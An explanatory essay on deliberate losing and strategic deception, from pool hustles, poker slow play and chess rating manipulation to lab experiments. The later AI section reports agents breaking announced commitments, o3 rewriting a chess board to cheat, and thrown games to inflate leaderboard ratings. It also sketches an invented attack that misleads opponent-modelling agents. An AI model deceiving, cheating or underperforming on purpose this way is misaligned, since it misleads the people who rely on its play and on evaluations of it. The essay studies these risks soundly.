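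The target also has to adapt within the period over which the agent's rewards count. In many training set-ups, both agents keep their strategies fixed during an episode and update them afterwards. If neither strategy responds to earlier moves, an agent cannot mislead the other in time to affect its own reward for that episode. LOLA addresses this by adding a term for the opponent's next update, and M-FOS by counting rewards across episodes. Alternatively, the target can respond to events within an episode, as Alon and colleagues' receiver does.

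Finally, the later gains must exceed the early losses. In the pool example, the hustle was profitable only when the second stake was more than about 3.3 times the first. Training that agent on games with equal stakes would teach it to win both. Rising stakes are the simplest way to make the hustle profitable, but a long match can also do this. In the row and column game, the stakes never change, but a single bad opening brings profits for up to eleven rounds.

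Even with all of this in place, the agent has to discover the behaviour. A planner with a good model can find it by calculation, but a trial-and-error learner has to lose on purpose and then exploit the result before training can reinforce the two together. The learner can easily stumble on this when one thrown game leads straight to a big win. If it needs to lose 50 games in a row before it gains anything, almost every partial attempt will lower its reward, and training will steer it away from the strategy long before it benefits.

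## Deliberate losing in human games

Unlike a trial-and-error learner, people can work out a profitable sacrifice in advance or learn it from others, and they have long done so in card games and chess tournaments. Economists have also studied the behaviour in the laboratory, where they can count how often it happens.

### Slow play

In poker, slow play means betting weakly with a very strong hand. The player checks (declines to bet) or calls (matches a bet) when she could raise it. She hopes opponents who would have folded (given up the hand) will stay in and add money to the pot.

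Suppose a player in a draw game with $2 bets has just made a full house, and two opponents have shown that they also have good hands. If she bets $2, one of them will probably call and the other might, so she would collect $2 or $4. Instead, she checks. The first opponent bets $2 and the second calls. She then raises by $2. The first opponent calls and the second folds, so she collects $6 in total.

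The check was risky because she would have collected nothing in that round if nobody had bet. In games with more cards to come, her opponents would also have seen the next card for free. In *The Theory of Poker* (1987), David Sklansky lists conditions that justify this risk. The player needs a very strong hand, and she must believe that a bet would drive her opponents out but that she can win a big pot if they stay. The free card should have a good chance of giving them the second-best hand, and little chance of giving them a better hand than hers or a good reason to keep drawing for one. The pot should also still be small, because a large one is worth winning immediately.

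A very small version of poker shows that slow play can work even on an opponent who knows exactly how often the player does it, not just on opponents who take a check at face value.

### Checking the best card

Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* reduces poker to three cards, numbered 1 to 3. Each player antes 1 unit and draws a card. The first player either bets 1 more unit or checks. If she bets, the second player calls or folds. If she checks, he can also check or bet. If he checks, the higher card wins the antes. If he bets, she calls or folds.

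Some choices are easy. Nobody should call with the worst card or fold the best one, and the first player gains nothing by opening with a bet on the middle card. That leaves her with three probabilities to choose:

- She bets the worst card, as a bluff, with probability a.
- She bets the best card with probability b.
- After checking the middle card and facing a bet, she calls with probability c.

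Suppose she bets and the second player holds the middle card. She has the worst card or the best, and he started out thinking them equally likely. If he folds, he loses his ante of 1. If he calls, he wins 2 against a bluff and loses 2 against the best card. He is indifferent when

(2a − 2b)/(a + b) = −1, which gives b = 3a.

If she bluffed more often than this, he would always call, and if she bluffed less often, he would always fold. Since b can't exceed 1, a can be at most 1/3. A similar calculation for the second player's bluffs gives c = a + 1/3. His best strategy is to bluff with the worst card a third of the time after a check and call with the middle card a third of the time after a bet.

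Any value of a from 0 to 1/3 is optimal for her, so she can check the best card as often as she likes if she adjusts her other choices to match. With a = 1/6, for example, she bets the best card half the time and slow-plays it the other half. Kuhn calls slow-playing "underbidding".

With the best card, she wins an average of 7/6 whether she bets or checks. If she bets, an opponent with the worst card folds and she wins 1, while an opponent with the middle card calls one time in three and she wins an average of 4/3. If she checks, an opponent with the middle card also checks and she wins 1, while an opponent with the worst card bluffs one time in three and she again wins an average of 4/3.

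When a = 1/6 and the second player holds the worst card, he knows there is a one in three chance that the first player has the best card if she checks, so her check doesn't fool him. He can't do better by never bluffing, because she could then safely fold the middle card to every bet.

In this version of the game, slow play is optional for the first player. She loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand, partly because she has to act first, and she loses the same amount if she never slow-plays. Kuhn also varied the size of the bet. If the bet is smaller than the ante, she should never check the best card. If it is between one and two times the ante, she should always check the best card and never bluff.

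For example, when the bet is 1.5 units, the second player bluffs with the worst card three times in seven after the first player checks. He needs to call with the middle card only one time in seven to keep her from bluffing. Her best card therefore wins the extra 1.5 units more often when she checks than when she bets. Hiding her strength saves her money against an opponent who makes no mistakes and knows her strategy. She loses 1/28 of a unit per hand, but she would lose 3/28 if a rule forced her to bet the best card every time.

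### Building a false image

Slow play happens within one hand. A player can also use many hands to give her opponents a false idea of how she plays, but this works only if an opponent adjusts to what he sees.

In Kuhn's game with a bet of 1, suppose she starts by bluffing every time she has the worst card. When he calls, he sees the card, and she loses 2 units instead of 1. These apparently expensive mistakes cost her nothing on average as long as he calls with the middle card only a third of the time, because the pots she wins when he folds exactly make up for the extra losses.

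He may conclude that she bluffs too much and start calling with the middle card every time, which is the right reply if she keeps bluffing. She then stops bluffing and bets only with the best card, which now earns her 3/2 on average instead of 7/6. Her overall result changes from a loss of 1/18 per hand to a gain of 1/18. But if she is slow to notice that he has adjusted, she loses an extra unit on each further bluff.

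An opponent who keeps calling one time in three can't be exploited this way, although slow play with the larger bet helped the player against such an opponent. A reputation for trapping people by checking strong hands can also work against a player, because others will take her bets less seriously and her bluffs will fail more often.

### Ratings as a public opponent model

Only people who have seen a poker player play know her image, but anyone can look up a chess player's rating. Tournament organisers also use ratings to decide who may enter sections reserved for weaker players, some of which offer substantial prizes.

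Most chess ratings use a version of the Elo system. It predicts a player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, from the difference between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating)/400))

After the game, the player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where the constant K controls how quickly ratings move. The formula counts a deliberate loss the same as an honest one, as the trusting target did in the pool example.

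Suppose a player's true strength and rating are both 1800, K is 20, and she throws a series of games to opponents rated 1800. Her expected score in the first game is 0.5, so losing lowers her rating by 10 points, to 1790. This slightly reduces her expected score in the next game, so that loss takes off 9.7 points. Her rating is about 1712 after 10 losses and about 1645 after 20. The twentieth loss takes off only 6 points because her expected score has fallen with her rating.

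She can now enter a section for players rated under 1700. Against a stranger correctly rated at 1645, the formula gives her an expected score of 0.50, but at her true strength of 1800 it should be 0.71. Over five rounds against such opponents, she should score about 3.5 points instead of 2.5, which could easily be enough for a prize.

When a player stops losing on purpose, her rating recovers slowly. Scoring 3.5 out of 5 would raise it by 20 points, so she would still be about 135 points underrated for her next tournament. She could benefit from the low rating again without moving, whereas a pool hustler has to find a new town after each big win.

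### Floors, peaks and caps

Organisers can make thrown games less useful by limiting how far losses can lower a rating. US Chess, the American federation, has traditionally given established players a rating floor, calculated by subtracting 200 points from their highest rating and rounding down to the next hundred. The player above would have a floor of 1600, so her 20 losses would all have counted, but she couldn't have lowered her rating much further. A floor still leaves some benefit from losing on purpose, and the rounding can increase it. Somebody who had once reached 1899 would also have a floor of 1600. If 1899 was still her true strength, she could be underrated by 299 points, which would give her an expected score of about 0.85 against an opponent with the same official rating.

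The 2014 Millionaire Chess Open in Las Vegas, which had a $1 million prize fund, used a stricter rule. It placed players by their highest rating since a cut-off date, so throwing games after reaching that peak couldn't get them into an easier section. The organisers also barred players with fewer than 26 rated games from every section below Under 2200. Otherwise a strong newcomer could have entered a weak section without throwing any games. Strong players of online games create the same problem when they open new accounts to play against beginners, which is known as smurfing.

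Golf has a longer history of the problem because a handicap affects the score directly. A player with a higher handicap subtracts more strokes, so a golfer who plays badly on purpose can later benefit in any competition that uses handicaps. The World Handicap System makes this harder by averaging only the best eight of a player's last twenty results, so a few bad rounds drop out of the calculation. To raise her handicap substantially, a golfer has to play badly in more than half of her recent rounds.

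The system also limits how fast a handicap can rise. Once it is 3 strokes above the player's lowest value of the past year, any further increase counts only half, and it can't go more than 5 strokes above that low. If her lowest handicap was 10 and her recent results would put her at 18, she gets 15. When she starts playing properly again, a round at least 7 strokes better than her handicap lowers it by an extra 1 or 2 strokes, which makes another big win harder.

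These rules are easy to apply because nobody has to prove that a player lost on purpose, but they also affect players who have really become weaker. An ageing chess player at his rating floor keeps a rating above his current strength. He has to play in sections that are too strong for him, and opponents who beat him gain more rating points than they should.

### Teaching a computer to back down

Tournament records seldom show why a player lost. In an experiment, however, researchers can fix the payoffs and the opponent's learning rule, then check whether people accept a worse result now to get a better one later, which economists call strategic teaching. The teacher usually tries to look stubborn and doesn't need to pretend to be weak.

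In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) had more than 600 people play against computer programs. Each person ran a firm that competed with a program's firm for 40 rounds, and both chose how much to produce in each round. The price was 109 minus their combined output, with a minimum of zero, and each unit cost 1 to make. Participants knew that their rival was a computer but not which of five learning rules it followed. Most played over the internet, where the only reward was a place on a public list of high scores. Others played in a laboratory in Bonn and earned an average of €10.17 for about half an hour.

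One of the programs played the best response to the human's last quantity, plus a little random noise. If both firms produce 36, each is best-responding to the other and earns 1,296. Suppose the human raises her output to 54. She earns only 972 in that round because the computer is still producing 36. The computer then cuts its output to 27, and she earns 1,458 in each round she stays at 54. She gives up 324 in the first round and gains 162 in each later round, so she breaks even after two more rounds and has 37 left in which to profit.

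She keeps making a smaller sacrifice. When the computer produces 27, she could earn 1,640 by producing 40, but the computer would then raise its output in the next round. A player who understands this waits until the last round to produce 40.

Dürsch and colleagues found that strategic teaching was common and profitable. People earned substantially more than four of the five programs. They quickly learned how to profit against the best-response program and one that learned by trial and error, usually by producing a large quantity and sticking to it. Human profits were highest against a program that repeated whatever had earned it the most in the past, but these profits depended heavily on luck.

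Some participants found more inventive methods that earned even more than a steady high output. The following cycle, calculated for the best-response program without noise, shows how that is possible:

| Round | Human produces | Computer produces | Human earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 108 | 33 | −108 |
| 2 | 70 | 0 | 2,660 |
| 3 | 54 | 19 | 1,890 |
| 4 | 42 | 27 | 1,638 |

In the first round she floods the market, the price falls to zero, and she loses money on every unit, when she could have earned about 1,400. But the computer expects another flood and produces nothing, so she has the market to herself in round 2. She then lets the computer's output recover gradually before flooding the market again. This cycle of one deliberate loss and three profitable rounds closely resembles a repeated hustle. It earns an average of 1,520 per round, compared with 1,458 for the best fixed quantity.

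The fifth program could not be exploited. It copied whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. If the human produces 54 while the program produces 36, she earns 972 and it earns 648, so it copies her. Both then produce 54, and neither makes any profit. This program did better on average than the people who played against it, and nobody beat it by much. A high output made the best-response program cut back, but it made this one produce more. As a result, both sides often ended up with very low profits or even losses.

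The result may not carry over to human opponents. The participants were far more aggressive towards the computers than people in a similar experiment were towards each other. *Dumbing down rational players* (Terracol and Vaksmann, 2009) reports that Dürsch and colleagues found no teaching in data from that human-against-human experiment. The players behaved much as simple learning models would predict.

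The production game also isn't zero-sum, and the evidence from zero-sum games is mixed. Dürsch and colleagues cite an experiment by Coricelli in which people exploited a computer that used a biased version of follow-the-leader. In another, by Shachat and Swarthout, people played much the same way whether they faced a human or a learning program.

### Teaching another person

Terracol and Vaksmann suspected that teaching had failed to appear between people because the earlier games were too complicated. They used one with three choices a side. The first number in each cell is the payoff of the row player, and the second is the payoff of the column player:

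| | Column: X | Column: Y | Column: Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: X** | 40, 52 | 22, 46 | 40, 52 |
| **Row: Y** | 35, 40 | 10, 20 | 44, 46 |
| **Row: Z** | 40, 52 | 30, 60 | 40, 52 |

The game has three equilibria in which neither player randomises. Both can play X, or one can play Y while the other gives way by playing Z. Each player most wants to be the one who plays Y.

Suppose both players have been playing X and the row player switches to Y. Her payoff immediately drops from 40 to 35. If the column player comes to expect Y, his best reply is Z, and she gets 44. If he takes five rounds to expect Y, she loses 25 points in that time and needs seven rounds at 44 to come out ahead. The column player has more to gain from the same tactic, since he loses 6 points per round at first and gains 8 per round later. If both try it at once, they get 10 and 20, far less than either would get by giving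 way.

The experiment had 76 participants, who knew they would play 30 rounds. Forty kept the same opponent throughout, and the other 36 faced randomly chosen opponents. Before every round, each participant stated how likely the opponent was to choose X, Y or Z, and the researchers paid more for accurate forecasts. They compared each choice with the one that would have paid the most if the player's forecast had been right.

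This comparison helps distinguish a sacrifice from a bad guess. Someone who plays Y because she wrongly expects Z is mistaken about her opponent, whereas someone who plays Y while expecting X knows that she could earn more in that round by choosing differently. She might still be careless or confused, so Terracol and Vaksmann looked at whether these choices followed a pattern. They found that players often chose an action with a poor immediate payoff when it was likely to push the opponent towards an outcome the players preferred. The larger the future gain from changing the opponent's behaviour, the more it influenced their choices.

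The more persistent teachers reached their favourite outcome, at their opponents' expense. However, asking people for forecasts before every round may make them think harder about their opponents than they otherwise would. Terracol and Vaksmann cite evidence that intrusive questions about beliefs can change how people play. They also dropped three of the twenty fixed pairs because some players gave inconsistent forecasts or never varied their answers or choices.

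Teaching can also benefit the person being taught. Hyndman, Terracol and Vaksmann (2009), in *Learning and Sophistication*, designed four games in which a pair can get stuck at an outcome that is worse for both. The row player earns 12 per round there. To lead her partner to the better outcome, she has to accept 8 or 0, depending on the game, until he follows, after which she earns 40 or 20. In the game most favorable to teaching, she gives up 4 per round and later gains 28, while in the least favorable she gives up 12 and later gains 8. Her partner's payoff rises from 32 to 45 in all four games. An early sacrifice can therefore honestly show what a player intends to do next.

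### Repaying a loan in order to keep a later one

Strategic teaching can also involve changing behaviour near the end, as in a hustle. In a repeated trust game, a borrower meets a series of lenders, who can see whether she repaid earlier loans. Suppose she earns 1 by repaying a loan and 3 by keeping the money, and nobody lends to her again after she defaults. Defaulting straight away earns her 3, while repaying seven loans and keeping the eighth earns her 10. With each repayment, she gives up the 2 more she would earn by defaulting in that round, to preserve her reputation until the last loan.

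*Sophisticated EWA Learning and Strategic Teaching in Repeated Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2000) uses data from experiments with games of this kind. It extends a model called experience-weighted attraction (EWA), in which players favour moves that have paid well or would have paid well in the past. The extended model adds sophisticated players, who understand that others learn this way. Some of these players look several rounds ahead and choose their moves partly to influence what the others learn.

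The model with teachers described and predicted people's choices better than the one in which everybody only adapted. It also predicted better than a version of the standard theory of reputation, in which lenders use Bayes' rule to work out whether the borrower is an honest type. In a later paper, *A learning-based model of repeated games with incomplete information*, Chong, Camerer and Ho allowed for some long-term players who think only about the current round, alongside others who teach.

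A model's better fit is less direct evidence than a stated forecast, but it suggests that some people gave up money early on because of the effect on later lenders. However, a borrower may also repay because she cares about being fair, and her early record would look the same as that of a borrower waiting to keep the last loan. Her choice in the final round is better evidence of her motive. The model's fit also can't be used to measure how much any particular borrower gained by teaching lenders.

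### The hustles nobody sees

Outside the laboratory, nobody asks players for a forecast before each shot, so observers have to infer why a player loses. A good hustler makes this difficult by sinking some hard shots and missing easy ones, so that her early wins look like luck. A chess player who loses 20 games in a row may be ill, drinking, taking bribes or preparing to enter a weaker section. Investigators who suspect bribery can look for payments and messages, but a player who lowers her own rating needs no accomplice, and her later success in the weaker section could also mean she has recovered from a bad year.

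The known cases are also an unusual sample. Efren Reyes, one of the best pool players of all time, hustled in the United States in the 1980s under the name Cesar Morales. People know about it because he later became famous under his own name. If a hustler is never recognised, her victims remember an ordinary stranger who got lucky when the stakes were high. Failed attempts go unnoticed too, since a target who wins a few small games and goes home has no reason to suspect anything. Without a count of either, nobody can say how often people lose on purpose or what they earn from it on average.

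The experiments do provide such a count, but for a different kind of sacrifice. Participants flooded markets, insisted on their favourite outcome or paid back loans, and their opponents learned what they were likely to do next. The participants had no skill to hide. Evidence about strong human players who pretend to be weak still comes mostly from memoirs, reputations and the rules that organisers have written to stop them.

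## What AI agents have been seen to do

Deliberate losing is easier to investigate in software than in people. Researchers can run the same agent a thousand times from the same position, tell it in half of the runs that no other game will follow, and replace its opponent with one that never sees the early results. They need comparisons like these to show that an agent lost on purpose.

### What would count as evidence

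The researcher first has to find out how well the agent can play. She can have it play single games with nothing at stake afterwards and record how often it wins. She then adds a larger second game against the same opponent. If the agent now does worse in the first game, the prospect of the second has changed how it plays.

That could still be unintentional, for example if longer instructions confuse the agent. So she also varies what the target learns. If the agent knows that the target won't see the result of the first game, it has no reason to lose on purpose, and its play should recover. Finally, she checks whether the target changes its decision after seeing a loss, and whether the agent benefits from that change.

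Detecting thrown games takes a lot of matches. The strong player in the two-game hustle won 80% of games when she tried, and against a suspicious target she threw a third of her first games, so she would win about 53% of them. With 100 matches in each condition, that drop would stand out clearly from chance, but with ten it could easily be luck. If she threw only one first game in twenty, her win rate in those games would fall to 76%, and a researcher would need about 1,700 matches in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

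Judging a move by how it looks is risky. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, quotes David Silver on the Go program AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Move 37 of the second game broke so many conventions that Go players thought the operator might have made a mistake, but the move turned out to be brilliant.

People can also mistake a blunder for a clever plan. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticise a study of language models that cheated at chess against the program Stockfish. They accept its main finding about the model o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks, because the model might be trying to confuse the engine. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the model might simply have played a bad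 move.

Summerfield and colleagues compare research on AI "scheming" with the attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. Those projects relied on impressive anecdotes until the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his chimp, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unknowingly prompting the right signs. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar danger when researchers write scenarios that come close to instructing a model to behave badly. They also distinguish capability from propensity. A model that gives wrong answers when told to has shown that it can follow instructions, which is little evidence of what it would do unprompted. By the same reasoning, a test for deliberate losing shouldn't explain the strategy to the agent, and the result should hold when the cover story changes.

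A preference for simple explanations can also lead researchers to miss real deception, because any single thrown game can be explained as a bad move. This is why comparing many games matters. The agent's written reasoning can help, but Summerfield and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether such text reflects how a model reaches its answers. If an agent wrote that it would lose now so that its opponent would raise the stakes, that would be a very good reason to compare its games, but it wouldn't replace the comparison.

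### Lies that paid from the first round

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for planned deception in repeated games. They put GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude-Opus-4.6 into groups of five agents, some with a single model and some mixed. The groups played six games, for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its action. The announcements were not binding and did not directly affect payoffs. After each round, the agents saw everyone's actions and payoffs and rated their trust in each other from 1 to 5. The researchers ran each of 126 combinations of game and group 20 times.

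In the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split the bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. The payoffs work out as follows, where k is the number of diners who order the expensive dish:

- A diner who orders the cheap dish gets 3 − 1.2k.
- A diner who orders the expensive dish gets 8 − 1.2k.

An agent gains 3.8 by ordering the expensive dish, whatever the others do. But if everyone orders it, each gets 2 instead of the 3 they would get if everyone ordered the cheap one.

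Agents often broke their word, but the rate depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so 96.7% of the time in the Diner's Dilemma but 15.3% of the time in Weakest Link, where everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. Claude's rate ranged from zero in Weakest Link to 61.9% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where one agent must make a sacrifice or all of them lose. Llama's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%.

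Shi and colleagues count a broken announcement as premeditated if the model's private plan already differed from it. In the games where the models broke announcements most often, over 90% of the breaches were premeditated. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the measure relies on what the models wrote about themselves. Their prompt also had separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ.

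Agents can break their word without hurting anyone. In all-Llama groups, the agents announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so each earned 2.99 per round, close to the most they could all earn together. GPT-5.2 agents broke their word about as often but always ordered the expensive dish, and each earned 2.

Some agents in the mixed groups did lose out to the others. One Llama agent among four GPT agents earned an average of 0.82 per round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. Among four Claude agents, Llama earned 0.02 and the Claude agents 2.62. These averages are exactly what would result if the majority always ordered the expensive dish and Llama ordered the cheap one in 31% of rounds with GPT and 52% with Claude. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, while GPT and Claude treated them as non-binding. Llama did even worse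 when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

This is exploitation through false beliefs, but no agent lost early to achieve it. The expensive dish was the majority's best choice in every round, and they were ahead from the first one. Unlike a pool hustler, who has to give up money to make her weakness believable, the agents could mislead with an announcement alone, so they had no reason to sacrifice early gains for a more convincing signal.

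An early sacrifice would make sense if the other diners judged an agent by its past orders. Suppose four of them order the cheap dish until somebody orders the expensive one, and then order the expensive one in every later round. Over ten rounds, an agent that always orders the expensive dish gets 6.8 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 24.8. If it orders the cheap dish nine times and the expensive one in the last round, it gets 33.8.

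That plan would show up in the data as good behaviour followed by a late betrayal. Most of the changes that Shi and colleagues recorded went the other way. In all-Claude groups playing the Diner's Dilemma, the agents broke every announcement in the first round but only 6% in the second. In a game about contributing to a shared pool, GPT and Claude each broke nearly every announcement at the start and fewer than one in ten near the end.

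The rate rose only for GPT in the Volunteer's Dilemma, from 10% in the first round to between 33% and 38% by the fifth. Shi and colleagues suggest that GPT learned to let others volunteer. But only 4.5% of its breaches were in the private plan, so there is little sign that it had planned to mislead the other players.

When GPT and Claude played the Diner's Dilemma together, they built up trust. Both began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, they were announcing their orders truthfully, and their trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to about 4. But they ordered the expensive dish throughout, and every agent earned exactly 2 per round, so neither model used the trust to gain anything.

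Every match lasted ten rounds, so the experiment can't show whether any agent would have opened differently if there had been no later rounds to plan for.

### Losing a prize to save a card

In *SAGE*, an agent built by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) lost a round on purpose and benefited later. SAGE gives a language model an approximate equilibrium strategy, an estimate of the opponent's style, and suggestions drawn from similar past games. One test game was Goofspiel, in which each player holds bidding cards numbered 1 to 5 and can use each once. Five prizes, worth 1 to 5 points, come up in random order. Both players bid at the same time, the higher card takes the prize, and equal bids split it.

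In one recorded game, SAGE classified its opponent as "Greedy", meaning a player who spends high cards on big prizes. When the 5-point prize came up, SAGE bid its 1 and lost to the opponent's 5, a move Chen and colleagues call a "planned loss". SAGE then won the next prize with its own 5 and finished ahead, 8.5 to 6.5.

The loss helped because it used up the opponent's best card. If a player loses with a 1 against a 5 in the first round, she has 2, 3, 4 and 5 left and her opponent has 1, 2, 3 and 4. If she can predict the remaining bids, she can beat each one by one point. Her advantage would be just as large if the opponent forgot the first round. As with the badminton pairs who wanted an easier draw, the benefit came from the result itself. In the recorded game, the equilibrium strategy also bid the 1 in that position 31% of the time, and that strategy doesn't rely on fooling anyone.

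SAGE also slow-played in Leduc Hold'em, a small poker game with two jacks, two queens and two kings. Holding a queen, it checked, although the equilibrium strategy would have bet 84% of the time. It reasoned that its opponent was probably a "Maniac" who would bet if given the chance, and it won 14 chips. The opponent was a language model instructed always to bet or raise, so SAGE didn't need to make it believe anything, even though the check looks like an attempt to hide a good card. Chen and colleagues chose this hand as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the trick worked.

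None of these experiments shows a clear case of an AI agent losing early games on purpose so that an opponent would underestimate it. Such a case needs both a sacrifice and a false belief, but the mixed groups in the Diner's Dilemma had only false beliefs, and the Goofspiel game had only a sacrifice. Neither experiment compared early play in games that had later rounds with early play in games that didn't. Long poker or negotiation tournaments between agents that remember each other would be a better place to look, because the stakes can rise and reputations can last.

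### Reading an opponent from a few games

Even if no agent has yet tried the hustle, some would make suitable targets. SAGE forms a picture of its opponent within about 15 games. After each game, it updates two beliefs about the opponent's style, one from the whole history and one from the last ten games, and combines them:

belief = 0.85 × whole-history belief + 0.15 × recent belief

SAGE sometimes misclassified opponents that weren't trying to mislead it. In Leduc Hold'em, it classified a "Maniac" as the similar "loose-aggressive" style, which did little harm. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game, it classified a cautious opponent as random and earned less.

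When Chen and colleagues removed SAGE's beliefs about its opponent, it earned 0.97 points less per game in Goofspiel, 0.13 less in Leduc Hold'em and 0.06 less in Liar's Dice. SAGE therefore relies on its opponent model most in Goofspiel, so a deceiver might do the most damage there. A false belief could also lower SAGE's score more than having no belief at all.

Here is an invented attack. A "Mirror" player always bids the value of the prize. The best reply is to bid one more than each prize from 1 to 4 and give up the 5-point prize with a bid of 1, which wins the game by 10 points to 5. A deceiver could imitate a Mirror player until SAGE settles on that reply. She then bids as follows:

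| Prize | SAGE's bid | Deceiver's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Deceiver |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | Deceiver |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | Deceiver |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | SAGE |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | Deceiver |

She wins this game 11 to 4. She loses 5 points in each lure game and gains 7 in each later one, so ten lures leave her ahead if SAGE's false belief lasts at least eight more games.

It is unclear whether it would. The heavy weight on the whole history helps her. If that part of the belief still points to Mirror, ten straight games of different behaviour can raise another style's combined probability to only about 15%. But a Mirror player would never bid 1 for a 4-point prize, so even one such bid is strong evidence against that style. SAGE's language model also receives the bids within a game, so it might abandon its plan at once.

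Chen and colleagues came closest to testing this with an opponent that changed style at the 20th game of 40. The experimenters set the change in advance, so the opponent wasn't responding to SAGE's beliefs. The table gives each method's total winnings in two of the games.

| Method | Goofspiel, before | Goofspiel, after | Leduc, before | Leduc, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 62 | 236 | 4 | 19 |
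| SAGE with a plain Bayesian belief | 11 | 46 | −24 | 17 |
| Equilibrium strategy | 15 | 92 | −5 | 15 |
| Language model alone | 13 | 139 | −13 | 17 |

SAGE did best in both games, and its mixture of old and recent evidence beat the version that used a plain Bayesian belief. But every method earned more after the opponents changed, even the equilibrium strategy, which ignores the opponent's style. This is probably because the new opponents were easier to beat, whereas a hustler becomes harder to beat. In Liar's Dice, where the opponent changed from a bluffer to a cautious player, the equilibrium strategy won 42 points in total and SAGE won 34.

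A target that stops learning is even easier to mislead. *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has GPT-4o build a diagram of how an opponent's observations lead to its decisions, then uses the diagram and examples of its own successful predictions to predict the opponent's next move. In one test game, players choose numbers from 1 to 100 and try to be closest to 80% of the group's average. The full system cut GPT-4o's prediction error from 43.0% to 25.3% and raised its win rate from 0.04 to 0.61.

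SOM learned from five warm-up episodes, and the researchers then froze its diagram to make the evaluation fair and repeatable. A rival who knew the schedule could play misleadingly for those five episodes, and SOM would use the resulting diagram for the whole evaluation. The opponents in the main experiments were language models using other reasoning methods, alone or in a random mix. In a third game, some players had to conceal their roles, which is different from misleading opponents about their ability.

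Cao and colleagues also copied a finished opponent model into weaker language models. With the copy, LLaMA-3-8B's win rate against that opponent rose from 0.07 to 0.31. Copying means that each new agent doesn't have to learn about the opponent itself, but it would also pass on any mistakes in the model. A deceiver who fooled one agent in five warm-up games could then profit from every agent that received a copy of its model, including agents she had never played.

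### Holding a belief and acting on it

A false belief helps the deceiver only if the target keeps it and acts on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested both in three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The researchers asked each model what it believed about an opponent, and trained probes, which are simple statistical tools, to predict a game's hidden facts from the model's internal activity. In four cases out of five, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers.

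Sobotka and colleagues then measured the correlation between the models' updates to these beliefs and the updates that Bayes' rule requires. For the internal beliefs, this correlation fell to less than half its initial value by the tenth round of a simple repeated game, and by the third turn in poker and a hidden-role game. The updates also became smaller than Bayes' rule requires.

Weak updating would slow a hustle but not prevent it. In the first pool example, a weak player was three times as likely to lose as a strong one, so each loss should have tripled the target's odds that the stranger was weak. The target was willing to play the $100 game once those odds exceeded 3 to 1, which took two losses. If each loss counted for half as much on a logarithmic scale, it would multiply the odds by only about 1.7, and the hustler would have to lose three times.

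Early losses might have a lasting effect on an opponent's model of a player. In the 15th round of a repeated game, the probes could recover the opponent's first and latest moves from Llama's internal activity more easily than those in between. Sobotka and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that an adversary could use its first moves to create an impression, play differently in the middle, and return to the original behaviour near the end. The same pattern might hurt a hustler, since the target would also have a clear record of the moves she made after she stopped pretending.

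The models were worse at acting on a belief than at forming one. In the repeated game, best-responding to the belief recovered by the probes would have beaten the model's own play about 95% of the time. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over random choice. The researchers also altered the models' internal activity to push them towards a different belief about the opponent. In the repeated game, this moved the models' choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In poker, gpt-oss's choices moved in the expected direction about as often as chance would predict.

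This experiment came close to planting a false belief directly in the model, yet it often failed to change what the model did. Beliefs written into the prompt had a much stronger effect on its actions, though they didn't reliably improve its results. An agent like SAGE, which gives its language model a written description of the opponent, may therefore be easier to mislead than a model that isn't given one.

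The same weaknesses would hinder a deceiver, which has to track what the target believes and choose its moves accordingly. Sobotka and colleagues found that models could usually identify an opponent from one pattern of play, but were less reliable when they first had to work out how each type of opponent should behave and then compare that with what they had seen. A hustler needs at least that much reasoning, and so does a target trying to work out why a strong player might lose. The models tested were open ones with at most 70 billion parameters, chosen mostly because their internal activity is accessible, and stronger models may well do better.

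### Thrown games on a leaderboard

Some leaderboards rank AI systems by having them play each other. The resulting rating is a public opponent model, like a chess rating, and can be abused in some of the same ways. But developers usually have less reason to lose on purpose, because they want a high rank, which losing immediately lowers, and there are no cash prizes set aside for weaker players. None of the experiments above looked for thrown games on a leaderboard, so what follows is reasoning from the rules.

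If agents remember nothing between games and every game counts equally, an agent can't gain anything by losing. Losing to mislead an opponent becomes possible when agents keep records of each other, as they did in Chen and colleagues' matches of 30 consecutive games. It becomes attractive if later games also count for more. For example, in a league where finalists can study each other's records from the qualifying games, an agent could throw one of those games to mislead a rival, provided it still qualified.

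Developers can remember past games even when their agents can't. A developer could enter a deliberately weak version, let rivals tune their systems against it, and replace it before the games that matter. The weak agent would be playing as well as it could, like the software whose owners gave it false payoffs.

A developer with two entries could also have one lose to the other on purpose. Suppose both have an Elo rating of 1800, each game moves ratings by at most 20 points, and the first entry throws ten games to the second. Their ratings end up at about 1722 and 1878. The second entry has gained 78 points without getting any better, so readers of the leaderboard overestimate it. This is ordinary match-fixing, but it also counts as strategic underperformance.

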